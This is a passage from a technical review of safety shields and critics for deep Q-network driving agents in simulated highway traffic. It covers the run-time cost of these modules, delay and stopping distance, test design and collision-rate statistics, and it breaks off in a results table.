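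| Stored in the replay buffer | Target for "faster" | Target for "slower" |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action with the outcome | 6.9 | None |
| Executed action with the outcome | None | 6.9 |
| Executed action with the outcome, and proposed action with a penalty | −1 | 6.9 |

When a shield replaces "faster" with "slower", storing the outcome under "faster" teaches the DQN that "faster" is harmless, which is true only while the shield is active. Storing the outcome under "slower" is correct but gives the DQN no information about "faster", so if the network already overestimates the value of "faster", it will keep proposing it. In both cases, the agent can come to depend on the shield and may crash without it.

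Adding a penalty teaches the agent to avoid the rejected action without having to crash. Nageshrao and colleagues do this, and so does Zoon, who stores the rejected action as if it had caused a collision and ended the episode. The target is then just the penalty and doesn't depend on the unknown next state. But the DQN also learns from the shield's false alarms.

Zoon also tested a way of teaching this without invented experiences, by adding a term to the loss:

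$$\lambda\sum_i O_i\,\frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j}}$$

$O_i$ is 1 if the shield would reject action $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are settings the builder chooses. The fraction is large when an action's Q-value is well above the others. Suppose "faster" has a Q-value of 10, the other two actions have 8 and 6, $\beta$ is 1, and the shield rejects only "faster". The sum is then 0.87, and it falls to 0.11 if training lowers the Q-value of "faster" to 6. This method keeps the penalty out of the reward, but the shield has to check every action, not just the proposed one. Zoon found that both methods taught the agent to stop proposing unsafe actions.

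But a penalty can also make the agent perform worse. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only agent to find the best path received no penalty and gave the shield three ranked actions. Agents that received penalties or proposed only one action found worse paths. Penalties did help in Krasowski and colleagues' tests, so the effect seems to vary with the task.

Alshiekh and colleagues advise keeping the shield on after training, even when the agent has learned from penalties, because nothing guarantees that it has unlearned every unsafe action. The Ford results support this advice, since the safety check never stopped intervening. The agent's dependence on the shield still matters if the shield stays on, because a sensor fault or a situation outside the shield's model can disable it without warning. A builder can measure this dependence by running the trained agent in a simulator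 with the shield off and counting the additional collisions.

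## What the safety module costs at run time

Traffic simulators such as highway-env and SUMO normally wait while the program chooses an action, so a safety module could take a second over each decision without changing the measured collision rate. On a real highway, the car would travel 30 metres in that time.

A module can add computing work in four places:

- extra networks, which add arithmetic to every decision
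- the safety check itself, which may be one formula or a long calculation
- repeated evaluation, when the program scores many candidate actions before it picks one
- work in advance or during training, which does not slow the finished car

Some methods have almost none of the first three costs. A collision penalty changes the reward in training and leaves the DQN the same size. Lipton and colleagues' fear network only supplies training targets, so a builder can delete it after training. SARAD uses its large language model only for exploration. Rieder and colleagues' highway shields took up to 50 seconds to compute, but at run time they need only a table lookup.

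### Counting the arithmetic

A small network spends most of its effort multiplying numbers by weights. For a network with 37 inputs, two layers of 256 units and 4 outputs, the count is

$$37\times256+256\times256+256\times4=9{,}472+65{,}536+1{,}024=76{,}032$$

A separate safety critic of the same size doubles this to 152,064 multiplications. If the critic shares the DQN's two layers and adds a second output head with four outputs, the extra cost is 1,024 multiplications, or 1.3%. A critic with one output per action for each of 20 future steps, like the one Kalweit and colleagues use, would need 80 outputs for four actions. On shared layers, these add 20,480 multiplications, or 27%.

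Yan and colleagues use a mixture of experts, in which several Q-networks each handle part of the decision and rules determine which actions are safe. Eleven networks of the size above, with 4, 3 or 2 outputs each, require about 832,000 multiplications if the program runs them all.

Even running all eleven networks takes little computation. A processor core that performs ten billion multiplications a second would run the single network in about 8 microseconds and all eleven in 83, during which a car at 30 m/s moves 2.5 millimetres.

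Sharing layers therefore saves very little time in a network this small, and it makes the critic and the DQN more likely to err together. If the shared layers give too little weight to a car in the next lane, the DQN may overrate a lane change just when the critic rates it as safe. Suppose the DQN picks a dangerous action in one decision in 100, and the critic misses one dangerous action in 20. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous action gets through once in 2,000 decisions. If their errors are related, so that the critic misses half of the dangerous actions the DQN picks, one gets through every 200 decisions.

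When the critic and the DQN share layers, training one can also interfere with the other. Every transition provides information about reward, but very few contain a crash, so the layers may lose features that only the critic needs. The DQN agents that Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues trained partly lost the ability to distinguish between actions in dangerous situations, and a critic on the same layers could lose it too. Separate networks aren't fully independent either, because they use the same inputs and usually learn from the same driving. But when the input is a short list of numbers, a separate critic adds so little computation that it is the better default.

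### Measured decision times

Schmidt and colleagues report no decision times for SafeDQN, nor do Yan and colleagues for their mixture of experts. The closest measurement comes from *Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Baimbetova, Yonekura and colleagues, 2026), which timed a driving DQN without a safety module. It was a dueling DQN, which estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action. In SUMO, on a workstation with an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, it took an average of 1.31 ms per decision (range 1.24 to 1.45 ms).

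If that network was about as small as the one above, multiplication accounts for less than 1% of the time. The rest is probably overhead, such as copying the inputs to the graphics card and starting the calculation. A critic that the program calls separately could then add another millisecond or so, while one that runs in the same call as the DQN would add much less.

Processing camera images can take far longer than running the critic. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, timed a safety filter for simulated robot arms on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The critic took less than 0.5 ms, but converting the camera images and a written safety instruction into its input took about 42 ms. The hand-written controller that the filter supervised needed less than 0.5 ms, so the filter made each decision roughly a hundred times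 slower. It makes sense to share an encoder this slow, because a second one would bring the total to about 85 ms, and these robots have only 50 ms between commands.

Repeated evaluation took even longer. When the critic rejects an action, the quickest response is to execute one from a policy trained only for safety, which brings the total to about 43 ms. Tabbara and colleagues preferred to stay close to the original action. In the version they timed, the program draws 100 random variations of the rejected action and 100 actions from the safety policy, scores all 200, and picks the passing action closest to the original. This took about 220 ms, more than four times the available 50 ms.

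The extra time improved task performance more than safety. Sampling had an equal or higher success rate in six of eight settings, and in one block-stacking task it raised the rate from 33% to 52%. In a camera-based grasping task, the robot collided in 46% of episodes with sampling and 44% without. The simulator paused while the filter ran, so these results exclude any harm from the delay.

A DQN with five actions avoids this extra computation because a single pass through the network scores all of them. The extra computation is needed again if the safety check simulates several decisions ahead, since five actions give 125 possible sequences over three decisions and 3,125 over five.

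Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, measured a fast check and a slow one in the same system. They used a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer that fits inside a robot. Their shield applies eight fixed checks, including one for collisions and one for whether the robot can still stop in time, and takes 14 ms. A learned model also predicts the outcomes of 16 candidate actions and ranks them. Encoding the scene takes 78 ms and each prediction 31 ms, so a full decision should take about

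$$78+16\times31+14=588\ \text{ms}$$

The measured median was 590 ms.

Nearly all of the reduction in collisions came from the 14 ms shield. Over 600 simulated episodes per configuration, a robot arm collided in 18% of episodes with no safety module, 4% with the shield alone and 3% with both the shield and the ranking. The ranking mainly helped the robot finish its task, raising the success rate from 55% to 62%. If the ranking is late, the robot doesn't wait and continues with unranked actions that have passed the shield. A driving system could use the same arrangement, applying a fast rule at every decision and using slower predictions only to help choose among permitted actions.

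### Shields for uncertain perception

The check takes a lot of computation when the car's surroundings are uncertain. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) extends a shield designed for perfect perception to sensors that make mistakes. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) models an agent that can't see its true situation and instead keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible situation. "Interval" refers to the ranges used for the sensor's error rates, which can't be determined exactly from a limited set of labelled examples.

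Their numerical example translates easily to driving. Suppose the next lane is either clear or occupied, and the belief $b$ that it is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor now reports "clear". It does so with a probability $w_1$ of 0.7 to 0.9 if the lane really is clear, and with a probability $w_2$ of 0.2 to 0.4 if it is occupied. The new belief is

$$b'=\frac{b\,w_1}{b\,w_1+(1-b)\,w_2}$$

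In the worst case, $b$ is 0.4, $w_1$ is 0.7 and $w_2$ is 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.54 that the lane change is safe. The best case gives 0.87. A shield that requires a probability of at least 0.6 even in the worst case must therefore block the lane change. A simpler shield that uses only the midpoint of each range calculates 0.73 and allows it.

Scarbro and Mangal compared three shields that track beliefs over time:

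- The single-belief shield uses one estimate of each error rate and keeps one belief.
- The sampling shield keeps up to 500 possible beliefs and tries 100 random sets of error rates at each step.
- The envelope shield solves a series of optimisation problems to find bounds that contain every possible belief, so it can't miss the worst case.

They also tested a shield that uses only the latest observation, and an earlier design that records which situations are possible but not how likely each is.

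A DQN trained without a shield chose the actions in four small simulated tasks: steering an aircraft along a runway by camera (16 possible situations), avoiding obstacles on a grid (50), balancing a pole on a cart (82) and crossing a grid with limited fuel (344). When a shield rejected the DQN's action, the program picked a permitted one at random.

The shields differed greatly in time per decision, excluding the DQN's own computation. In the aircraft task, on an AMD EPYC 9454P server processor, the single-belief shield took 9.4 microseconds, the sampling shield 21.2 ms and the envelope shield 83.1 ms. In the fuel task, the single-belief shield took less than a millisecond and the sampling shield took 383.9 ms. The envelope shield was too slow to use in the pole and fuel tasks.

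The table shows the gains from the slower shields. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action. Each row uses whichever of nine safety thresholds led to the fewest failures in 200 runs.

| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Single-belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Aircraft | Sampling | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| Aircraft | Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
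| Obstacles | Single-belief | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Obstacles | Sampling | 8.5% | 86% | 5.5% |
| Obstacles | Envelope | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |

In the aircraft task, the envelope shield reduced failures by ten percentage points but took almost 9,000 times as long as the single-belief shield. Some of that reduction may be due to a lucky choice of threshold. At a stricter threshold, the envelope shield's failure rate rose from 25.5% to 34%, although a stricter shield should normally fail less. In another experiment, with sensor errors chosen to cause as many failures as possible, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the envelope shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield. The envelope shield got stuck in 19.5% of those runs, compared with 0.5% for the single-belief shield.

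The gain in the obstacle task is clearer, but the agent also completed fewer than half as many runs. In the other two tasks, slower shields brought little benefit. In the pole task, every shield that could run failed in 0.5% to 1.5% of runs. In the fuel task, the single-belief and sampling shields never failed, but the single-belief shield got stuck in 84% of runs and the sampling shield in all of them. With a lenient threshold, the shield that used only the latest observation completed 97% of fuel-task runs safely and failed in 3%.

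The ranking also changes if the builder chooses the threshold that maximizes safe completions. The single-belief shield then completes 63% of aircraft runs and 42% of obstacle runs, compared with 53% and 31% for the envelope shield. Scarbro and Mangal consider the single-belief shield the strongest lightweight default in their tests.

The envelope shield's safety guarantee weakens with every decision. In these tasks, with a threshold of $\beta$, the probability of staying safe over $H$ decisions is at least $\beta^H$, provided the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. For a threshold of 0.95 and 20 decisions, this lower bound is 36%. Over the 320 decisions in one of Yan and colleagues' episodes, it is practically zero. A 99% guarantee over 320 decisions would need a threshold of 0.99997, which would probably block almost every action when the sensor is noisy.

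### How delay turns into distance

A car at 30 m/s travels 3 centimetres per millisecond. The table converts the measured times into distance at that speed. Only the 1.31 ms figure comes from a driving DQN. The others come from robot arms and the aircraft task, on different hardware, so they indicate rough magnitudes and can't be used to rank the methods.

| Computation | Hardware | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
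|---|---|---|---|
| Single-belief shield, aircraft | EPYC 9454P | 0.0094 ms | Under 1 mm |
| Driving DQN, no safety module | RTX 2080 Ti | 1.31 ms | 4 cm |
| Eight fixed checks, robot arm | Jetson AGX Orin | 14 ms | 42 cm |
| Sampling shield, aircraft | EPYC 9454P | 21.2 ms | 64 cm |
| Image encoder, critic and safety policy, robot arm | H100 | 43 ms | 1.3 m |
| Envelope shield, aircraft | EPYC 9454P | 83.1 ms | 2.5 m |
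| 200 candidate actions, robot arm | H100 | 220 ms | 6.6 m |
| 16 candidate actions, robot arm | Jetson AGX Orin | 590 ms | 17.7 m |

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network ...*, a study of camera-based driving, add this distance to the usual stopping distance:

$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}}+vL$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $a_{\max}$ is the maximum braking deceleration and $L$ is the delay between sensing and acting. At 30 m/s with braking of 6 m/s², a delay of 100 ms increases the stopping distance from 75 to 78 metres. A distance rule that leaves out $vL$ underestimates the stopping distance by those 3 metres.

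If a hazard appears just after one decision, the agent can't respond until the next. At one decision a second, this delay can add up to 30 metres to the distance the car travels before the agent responds, compared with 4 centimetres for the DQN's own computation. At eight decisions a second, the delay adds at most 3.75 metres. Deciding more often therefore shortens that distance far more than speeding up a small network does, as long as the safety module can finish within the shorter interval.

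### Worst-case and average time

A module that is fast on average can still be late when it matters. In Zhong and colleagues' system, the slowest 1% of decisions on the robot's own computer took 870 ms or more, against the median of 590 ms. Sending the predictions to a faster computer over a local network cut the median to 165 ms, but the slowest 1% still took at least 310 ms. (They also report that only 0.4% of decisions exceeded a limit of 300 ms, which doesn't fit with that figure.)

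Language models can be slower still. Baimbetova and colleagues also let a small one, Gemma3-1B, choose the car's actions directly. It took 118 ms on average and up to 1.26 seconds, in which time a car at 30 m/s travels 38 metres. The true average may be higher. The shortest recorded time was 0.06 ms, too short for a language model to write an answer. Their program starts some requests ahead of time, so it probably sometimes measured only the time taken to collect a finished answer.

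Suppose a safety module usually takes 20 ms but overruns a 125 ms interval once in 1,000 decisions. At eight decisions a second, that happens about every two minutes. The builder has to decide in advance what the car does when the module overruns. For example, the car could execute the fallback action, or repeat the last action if it still passes a simple distance rule.

A network of fixed size takes nearly the same time at every decision, as the narrow range for the dueling DQN shows. A check that examines each nearby car in turn takes longer in dense traffic, where delays are most dangerous. The builder should therefore time the complete system in dense traffic, on the computer that will be in the car, processing one situation at a time. Rare delays only show up in long tests. At eight decisions a second, 100,000 decisions take about three and a half hours and would include around 100 delays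 of a kind that occurs once in 1,000 decisions.

### When added delay causes collisions

Weng and Yun tested the effect of delay in CARLA. A network drove a car through two towns using a single camera, and they delayed each new command by a set time while the car continued with the previous one. They tested four versions of the network, with 12 runs for each combination of version and delay.

With up to 100 ms of added delay, the networks completed 92% to 100% of their routes and had collisions in 0% to 25% of runs. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms. At 200 ms, 83% to 100% of runs had a collision, and none of the networks completed more than one route in 12.

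A single run changes a rate by eight percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little, but the drop between 100 and 200 ms is far too large to be chance. From 100 ms upwards, Weng and Yun also lengthened the time between commands to match the delay, so the drop reflects both later reactions and fewer commands.

The 150 ms figure doesn't carry over to a highway DQN. The network in this experiment controlled the steering, so a late command could send the car out of its lane. With a highway DQN, ordinary controllers keep steering between decisions, even when decisions are a second apart. A builder can find the limit for a particular system in the same way, by increasing the delay before its actions until collisions rise, while keeping the interval between decisions fixed.

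Weng and Yun also tried using extra computing time only where it helped. Their network normally used a smaller image, which is faster to process, and switched to the full image within 5 metres of a traffic light. With delays of 100 to 150 ms, it completed every route without a collision and ran 17 red lights, compared with 43 for a network that always used the smaller image. The switch relied on knowing where the lights were. A safety module could similarly run its slow check only when another car is close, if a fast rule can reliably detect this.

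### Shields that allow for delayed observations

A shield can account for a delay that the builder can't remove. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Graz University of Technology, extends precomputed shields to handle late observations and tests them in CARLA. It models driving as a game in which the agent must act before it sees the other side's latest moves. An action counts as safe only if it is safe in every situation the car could be in by now.

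The Ford rule, $d-3v>15$, can pass an action that should fail if the observation is old. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car with a gap of 18 metres, and both are travelling at 30 m/s. The rule is satisfied with 3 metres to spare. But if the observation is 0.25 seconds old and the car ahead has been braking at 6 m/s² since then, the gap has shrunk by only 0.19 metres but is now closing at 1.5 m/s. The left side of the rule is therefore $17.8-4.5=13.3$, and the action should fail. Adding 0.19 metres to the safety margin would miss most of this change, which comes from the other car's lower speed.

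The shield must also account for commands that the program has sent but the car has not yet carried out. With five actions and a delay of two decisions, the advance computation must cover 25 possible pairs of pending commands. On the road, the program has a record of which pair it sent, so most of the extra computation happens before the car drives. A longer delay also makes the shield more cautious on the road, because more situations are possible and fewer actions are safe in all of them.

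## Designing a test that can show fewer collisions

If a DQN with a safety module crashes less often than one without, the cause may be the module, but it may also be more tuning, slower driving or easier traffic. A good test rules out these other explanations and runs long enough to rule out luck.

### Which versions to compare

A builder should train and test at least five versions:

| Version | During training | During testing |
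|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | No module | No module |
| Tuned penalty | Larger collision penalty, no module | No module |
| Training only | Module on | Module off |
| Deployment only | No module | Module on |
| Both | Module on | Module on |

All five need the same network size, the same number of training steps and the same reward apart from the penalty. The tuned penalty is included because changing one number in the reward may prevent as many collisions as adding a whole module. The penalty and the module need equal tuning, so a builder who tries 20 risk limits should also try 20 penalties.

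The training-only version shows whether the DQN has learned to drive safely or depends on the module. Comparing the last two versions shows whether training with the module helps an agent that will still use it after training. A simple car-following rule with the module on is also worth testing. If the rule does as well as the DQN, the learning has added little.

Published comparisons usually leave some of these out. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026) trained a DQN to join a platoon, a line of automated vehicles driving close together. They compared a TTC penalty in training with a TTC shield in deployment, using the same limits for both, but did not combine the two. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) ran the same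 trained DQN with and without a shield. That isolates the shield's effect in deployment, but it can't show whether a larger penalty would have worked as well. Tomashevskiy's later study, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes a version with a fixed safety limit, which helps separate the benefit of having any limit from the benefit of adapting it to traffic.

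The module's threshold should be tested at several values too. Suppose the plain DQN crashes in 3% of episodes at an average of 25 m/s, and the version with the module crashes in 1% at 22 m/s. The plain DQN might also reach 1% if it drove at 22 m/s. Testing several thresholds and several penalties gives each version a curve of collision rate against speed. The module is better at speeds where its collision rate is lower. The builder should choose the final threshold on one set of traffic and report results on another, because the best result among many thresholds is partly due to luck.

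### Safe driving and not driving

A car can avoid crashing in a roundabout by never entering it. In *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving*, Cao and Yun (2022) therefore sorted test episodes by whether the car collided, reached its destination within 13 seconds, or did neither, which they call freezing. They trained each method five times in highway-env and tested it over 10,000 episodes. The table shows the roundabout results for a DQN, PPO, A2C (a method similar to PPO), and a DQN with an attention network. The last column excludes the frozen episodes.

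| Method | Collision | Success | Freezing | Collisions when not frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 14.7% | 34.0% | 51.3% | 30% |
| A2C | 7.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 13% |
| PPO | 20.5% | 74.4% | 5.1% | 22% |
| DQN with attention | 12.8% | 83.9% | 3.3% | 13% |

The DQN froze in half its episodes and crashed more often than PPO in the rest, so its lower overall collision rate does not show that it drove more safely. Cao and Yun describe one episode in which the DQN waited at the roundabout entrance when it seemed safe to go, started moving once the roundabout was empty, and ran out of time.

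At an intersection, adding attention cut the DQN's collision rate from 56.9% to 14.6%. The success rate rose by 23 percentage points and the freezing rate by 19, so freezing replaced nearly half of the eliminated collisions. Cao and Yun noticed that crashes between other vehicles sometimes blocked the road, and waiting behind one also counts as freezing, so not all of the freezing was excessive caution. Recording how long the car stands still with a clear road ahead would distinguish excessive caution from waiting behind a crash.

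A car can also keep moving and still fail at its task. In Yan and colleagues' highway-exit test, one agent avoided collisions in 97.8% of episodes but took the exit in only 0.1%. Yin and colleagues count a join as abandoned when their shield aborts it, which happened in 6% to 8% of the DQN's attempts in the heaviest traffic.

A collision rate is therefore hard to interpret without these other measures:

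- near misses, such as the share of time with a TTC below two seconds
- average speed
- task completion
- freezing or abandonment
- intervention rate
- decision time, including the slowest 1% of decisions

The intervention rate shows how often the shield overrides the learned policy. If a shield changes 40% of the decisions, the test largely measures the fallback action. The near-miss measure should also differ from the module's own check. A shield that blocks every action with a predicted TTC below two seconds will almost certainly reduce the count of TTCs below two seconds, whether or not it prevents crashes.

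Reward can't replace these measures. In *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation*, Toadere (2025) used highway-env to compare a DQN with QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible returns instead of only their average. The study also included cautious versions of QR-DQN that rate each action by the average of its worst 10% or worst 40% of predicted returns. On a four-lane road, the standard QR-DQN and the 40% version earned almost the same reward (32.6 and 32.4), but the standard version crashed in 5.2% of episodes and the 40% version in 2.7%.

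*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) is a good example, from outside driving, of reporting safety and task completion together. It describes a shield for a simulated car that must climb a hill. With the shield, all 30 DQN training runs avoided unsafe steps, up from 9 without it, and the number that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28. With SARSA, another learning method, the safety gain was the same, but the number of runs that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20.

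Tomashevskiy's comparison of one DQN with and without a shield is much harder to assess. It covers collisions and near misses but not speed, task completion or the measured intervention rate. Some of the numbers also look wrong. In three kinds of merging traffic, the unshielded DQN has collision rates of 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254, and minimum distances of 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41. The ± values for collisions, near misses and distance are also identical. Measurements in different units are unlikely to match like this by chance, so at least one of the tables probably contains a copying error.

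### Collisions per episode and per kilometre

Measuring collisions per episode rather than per kilometre can change which policy looks safer. If policy A has 2 collisions in 100 episodes of 300 metres each, and policy B has 1 in 100 episodes of 100 metres each, B has fewer collisions per episode but A has fewer per kilometre.

| Policy | Per episode | Distance driven | Per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
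| A | 2% | 30 km | 0.067 |
| B | 1% | 10 km | 0.1 |

B crashes half as often per episode but 1.5 times as often per kilometre. This can easily happen when episodes have a fixed duration, because a slower car covers less road. A rate per hour has the same weakness as a rate per episode, since a stationary car adds hours without adding risk. The rate per kilometre should use the distance actually driven, because a crash cuts an episode short.

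Some studies count vehicles instead. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) used an extended DQN to control many vehicles at 14 junctions, and defined the collision rate as the share of all vehicles that collided. With 7,897 vehicles, a rate of 0.6% means that about 47 collided in a run of 1,000 seconds. The same result could be 100% if the rate were the share of runs with a collision.

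### How many episodes a test needs

If the true collision rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no collisions in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 3% and 100 episodes, this is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. A test with no collisions in 100 episodes is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 episodes the limit is about 0.3%, and in general it is roughly $3/n$. (The 3.6% given earlier for 100 trials comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.)

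Comparing two policies takes more episodes. To detect a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it) and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each policy needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Rates to tell apart | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

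Yan and colleagues used 100 episodes for most of their test conditions, enough to reveal a large failure but not to tell a 2% collision rate from a 1% rate. Toadere cites an earlier highway study that tested a DQN for only 20 episodes in each of three driving modes and gave completion rates such as 95.875%. A share of 20 episodes has to be a multiple of 5%, so that number probably measures something else, perhaps the average share of each episode that the car survived.

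Giving every policy the same starting traffic prevents one from doing better just because it got easier episodes. Toadere did this by using the episode's number as its random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). The traffic will still diverge once the policies choose different actions.

### Why one trained network is not enough

More test episodes give a better estimate of how often one trained network crashes, but not of how often another network trained with the same method would crash. A new seed changes the initial weights and the random exploration, which in turn changes the experience the network learns from.

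Toadere tested five DQNs for 1,000 episodes each on the three-lane road used in training. They crashed in 20.4% of episodes on average. The standard error calculated from the differences between the five networks is 5.9 percentage points, about ten times the 0.6 points that would result from treating the 5,000 episodes as independent tests of one policy.

The most cautious QR-DQN crashed in 5.7% of episodes, with a standard error of 1.7 points. This looks like a decisive improvement, but Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to vary by different amounts, divides the difference by the combined error:

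$$t=\frac{20.4-5.7}{\sqrt{5.9^2+1.7^2}}\approx2.4$$

With only five networks per method, this gives a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The cautious version may well be safer, but five training runs per method are too few to show it. If both methods varied as much as the DQN did, distinguishing 20% from 10% would take nearly 30 training runs of each.

Small numbers of runs can also produce differences that aren't real. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings into two groups of five and found that the groups' results differed significantly. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give a similar example, in which a comparison of two equally good algorithms produced a p-value of 0.031. They recommend Welch's test and explain how to choose the number of runs in advance. Bootstrap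 intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the results, are a common alternative, but *Position* (2024), a study of benchmarking methods, found them unreliable with fewer than about 100 runs per algorithm and task.

If testing time is limited, it is better to test more networks than to run more episodes on each. With the spread that Toadere found, testing 25 networks for 200 episodes each would give a standard error of about 2.7 points, compared with 5.9 for five networks tested for 1,000 episodes each. Both designs use 5,000 test episodes, but the first requires training five times as many networks. The builder should also publish each network's collision rate, because an average of 2% could come from ten similar networks or from nine that never crash and one that crashes in 20% of episodes.

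A sweep over six traffic densities and five thresholds involves 30 comparisons. If the module has no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 79%. Colas and colleagues suggest dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. Alternatively, the builder can choose one main comparison beforehand and treat the others as exploratory.

### Making the traffic dense and difficult

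A description of dense traffic needs to include speeds as well as the number of vehicles and the distances between them, because all three affect how hard a test is. Yan and colleagues define six levels, from 8 vehicles spaced 20 to 30 metres apart to 44 vehicles spaced 5 to 10 metres apart. They train at the third level and test at all six. The other cars start at only 5 to 6 m/s, so a 10-metre gap gives the driver behind nearly two seconds, compared with a third of a second at 30 m/s.

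Flow, the number of vehicles passing a point each hour, combines the two. Yin and colleagues vary it separately on each lane, up to 2,000 vehicles an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. Even with the TTC penalty, their DQN's success rate fell below 90% when the lane it had to enter carried 2,000 vehicles an hour. This happened whether the lane it was leaving was busy or nearly empty, which an average over both lanes would not have shown.

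The collision rate also depends on how the other drivers behave. Yan and colleagues mix three driving styles, with preferred gaps of 5, 10 and 15 metres. In their hardest tests, a car in the next lane may force its way in when the ego vehicle comes close, with a probability of one in nine for aggressive drivers and one in 27 for cautious ones. The simulator's ordinary drivers can be much more helpful. In Cao and Yun's junctions, they predict collisions three seconds ahead and the driver without priority brakes, so a low collision rate in such traffic is partly due to the other drivers.

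Rankings from one kind of traffic may not hold in another. When Toadere raised the traffic density 50% above the training level, the DQN's collision rate rose from 20.4% to 81.4%, and the most cautious QR-DQN lost its advantage, going from 5.7% to 84.6%. Less traffic isn't always safer. When Fan cut the number of vehicles by a quarter, the collision rate fell in 13 of 20 configurations but rose in the other seven.

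A test in difficult traffic can also be shorter, because crashes are more frequent. *Safety-Prioritized, Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Traffic Flow Optimization in a 3D City-Wide Simulation Environment* (2025) describes a simulation in which realistic collisions were too rare for statistical tests, so the experiment used an environment with many more collisions. The collision rate measured there applies only to that environment, so a builder who uses this method should also run a longer test in ordinary traffic.

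### What perfect knowledge leaves untested

A real car may detect another vehicle late, lose it behind a truck or place it in the wrong lane, unlike an agent that reads exact positions and speeds from the simulator. Small measurement errors also matter near a threshold. If a car 20 metres ahead is closing at 8 m/s, the TTC is 2.5 seconds, and a shield with a three-second limit should step in. If the sensor measures 6 m/s, the TTC appears to be 3.3 seconds and the shield does nothing. Overestimating the closing speed causes needless braking, which a test with perfect data can't reveal.

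The builder can add such errors to the simulation by adding noise to the measured speeds, delaying the observations and randomly removing some vehicles from the input. The DQN and the module should receive the same faulty data, as they would if they shared sensors. If only the module receives the simulator's exact values, some of its benefit may come from better information, which a plain DQN could also have used.

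## Collision rates reported in dense traffic

Some safety modules have cut the collision rate in dense simulated traffic by more than 90 percentage points. Others have made no measurable difference, and two made the car crash far more often in ordinary merging traffic. The result depends heavily on the comparison agent, the cars' speed and whether other drivers cut in.

### A distance rule and eleven Q-networks

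The largest improvements come from Yan and colleagues. Their system applies a safe-distance rule to four neighbours: the cars ahead and behind in the ego vehicle's lane, and the cars ahead and behind in the next lane. A neighbour passes if the rear car of the pair could still stop in time when the front car brakes as hard as it can. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s behind a car at 5.5 m/s, both can brake at 6 m/s², and the ego vehicle reacts after one decision interval of 0.125 seconds. It then needs a gap of

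$$10\times0.125+\frac{10^2}{2\times6}-\frac{5.5^2}{2\times6}\approx7.1\ \text{metres}$$

A fixed table turns the four results into a list of permitted actions. The agent has four actions here, because "lane change" is a single action and the program works out the direction.

| Neighbours that fail the rule | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| None | All four |
| Only cars in the next lane | Faster, idle, slower |
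| Car behind in own lane | Faster, idle, lane change |
| Car ahead in own lane | Slower, lane change |
| Cars ahead and behind in own lane | Lane change |
| The same, and a car in the next lane | Idle |

The last row ensures that the car always has a permitted action. But "idle" there means holding speed when the car in front is too close, so this default may not be safe.

The mixture of experts has eleven Q-networks in three layers: one for the full set of four actions, four for the sets of three and six for the pairs. The first network chooses among all four actions. If the table rejects its choice, the program uses the network trained on the other three actions, and if the table rejects that choice too, it uses the network trained on the remaining two. If the table rejects all three choices, the program takes the last action.

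A simpler baseline in the same study, the safe-action check, does this with one network by going down the DQN's ranking until an action passes. Whether checking actions helps is therefore a separate question from whether having eleven networks helps.

Yan and colleagues trained all systems at level C, the third of six traffic levels (A to F), with 24 vehicles and initial gaps of 10 to 20 metres. They plot the two-lane results for each level but do not give the rates. In the plot, the plain DQN's safety fell the most as traffic became denser, while the full system stayed close to collision-free at every level. The merging and exit tests used only level C.

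The next table gives the percentage of test episodes without a collision. "Forced" means cars in the next lane sometimes cut in when the ego vehicle comes close. The Lagrangian DQN learns its penalty weight. In the expert-takeover system, a rule-based driver takes over from the DQN when the situation is dangerous.

| System | Two-lane | Merging | Exit | Two-lane, forced | Merging, forced | Exit, forced |
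|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 8.6 | 97.3 | 62.1 | 5.0 | 62.0 | 27.5 |
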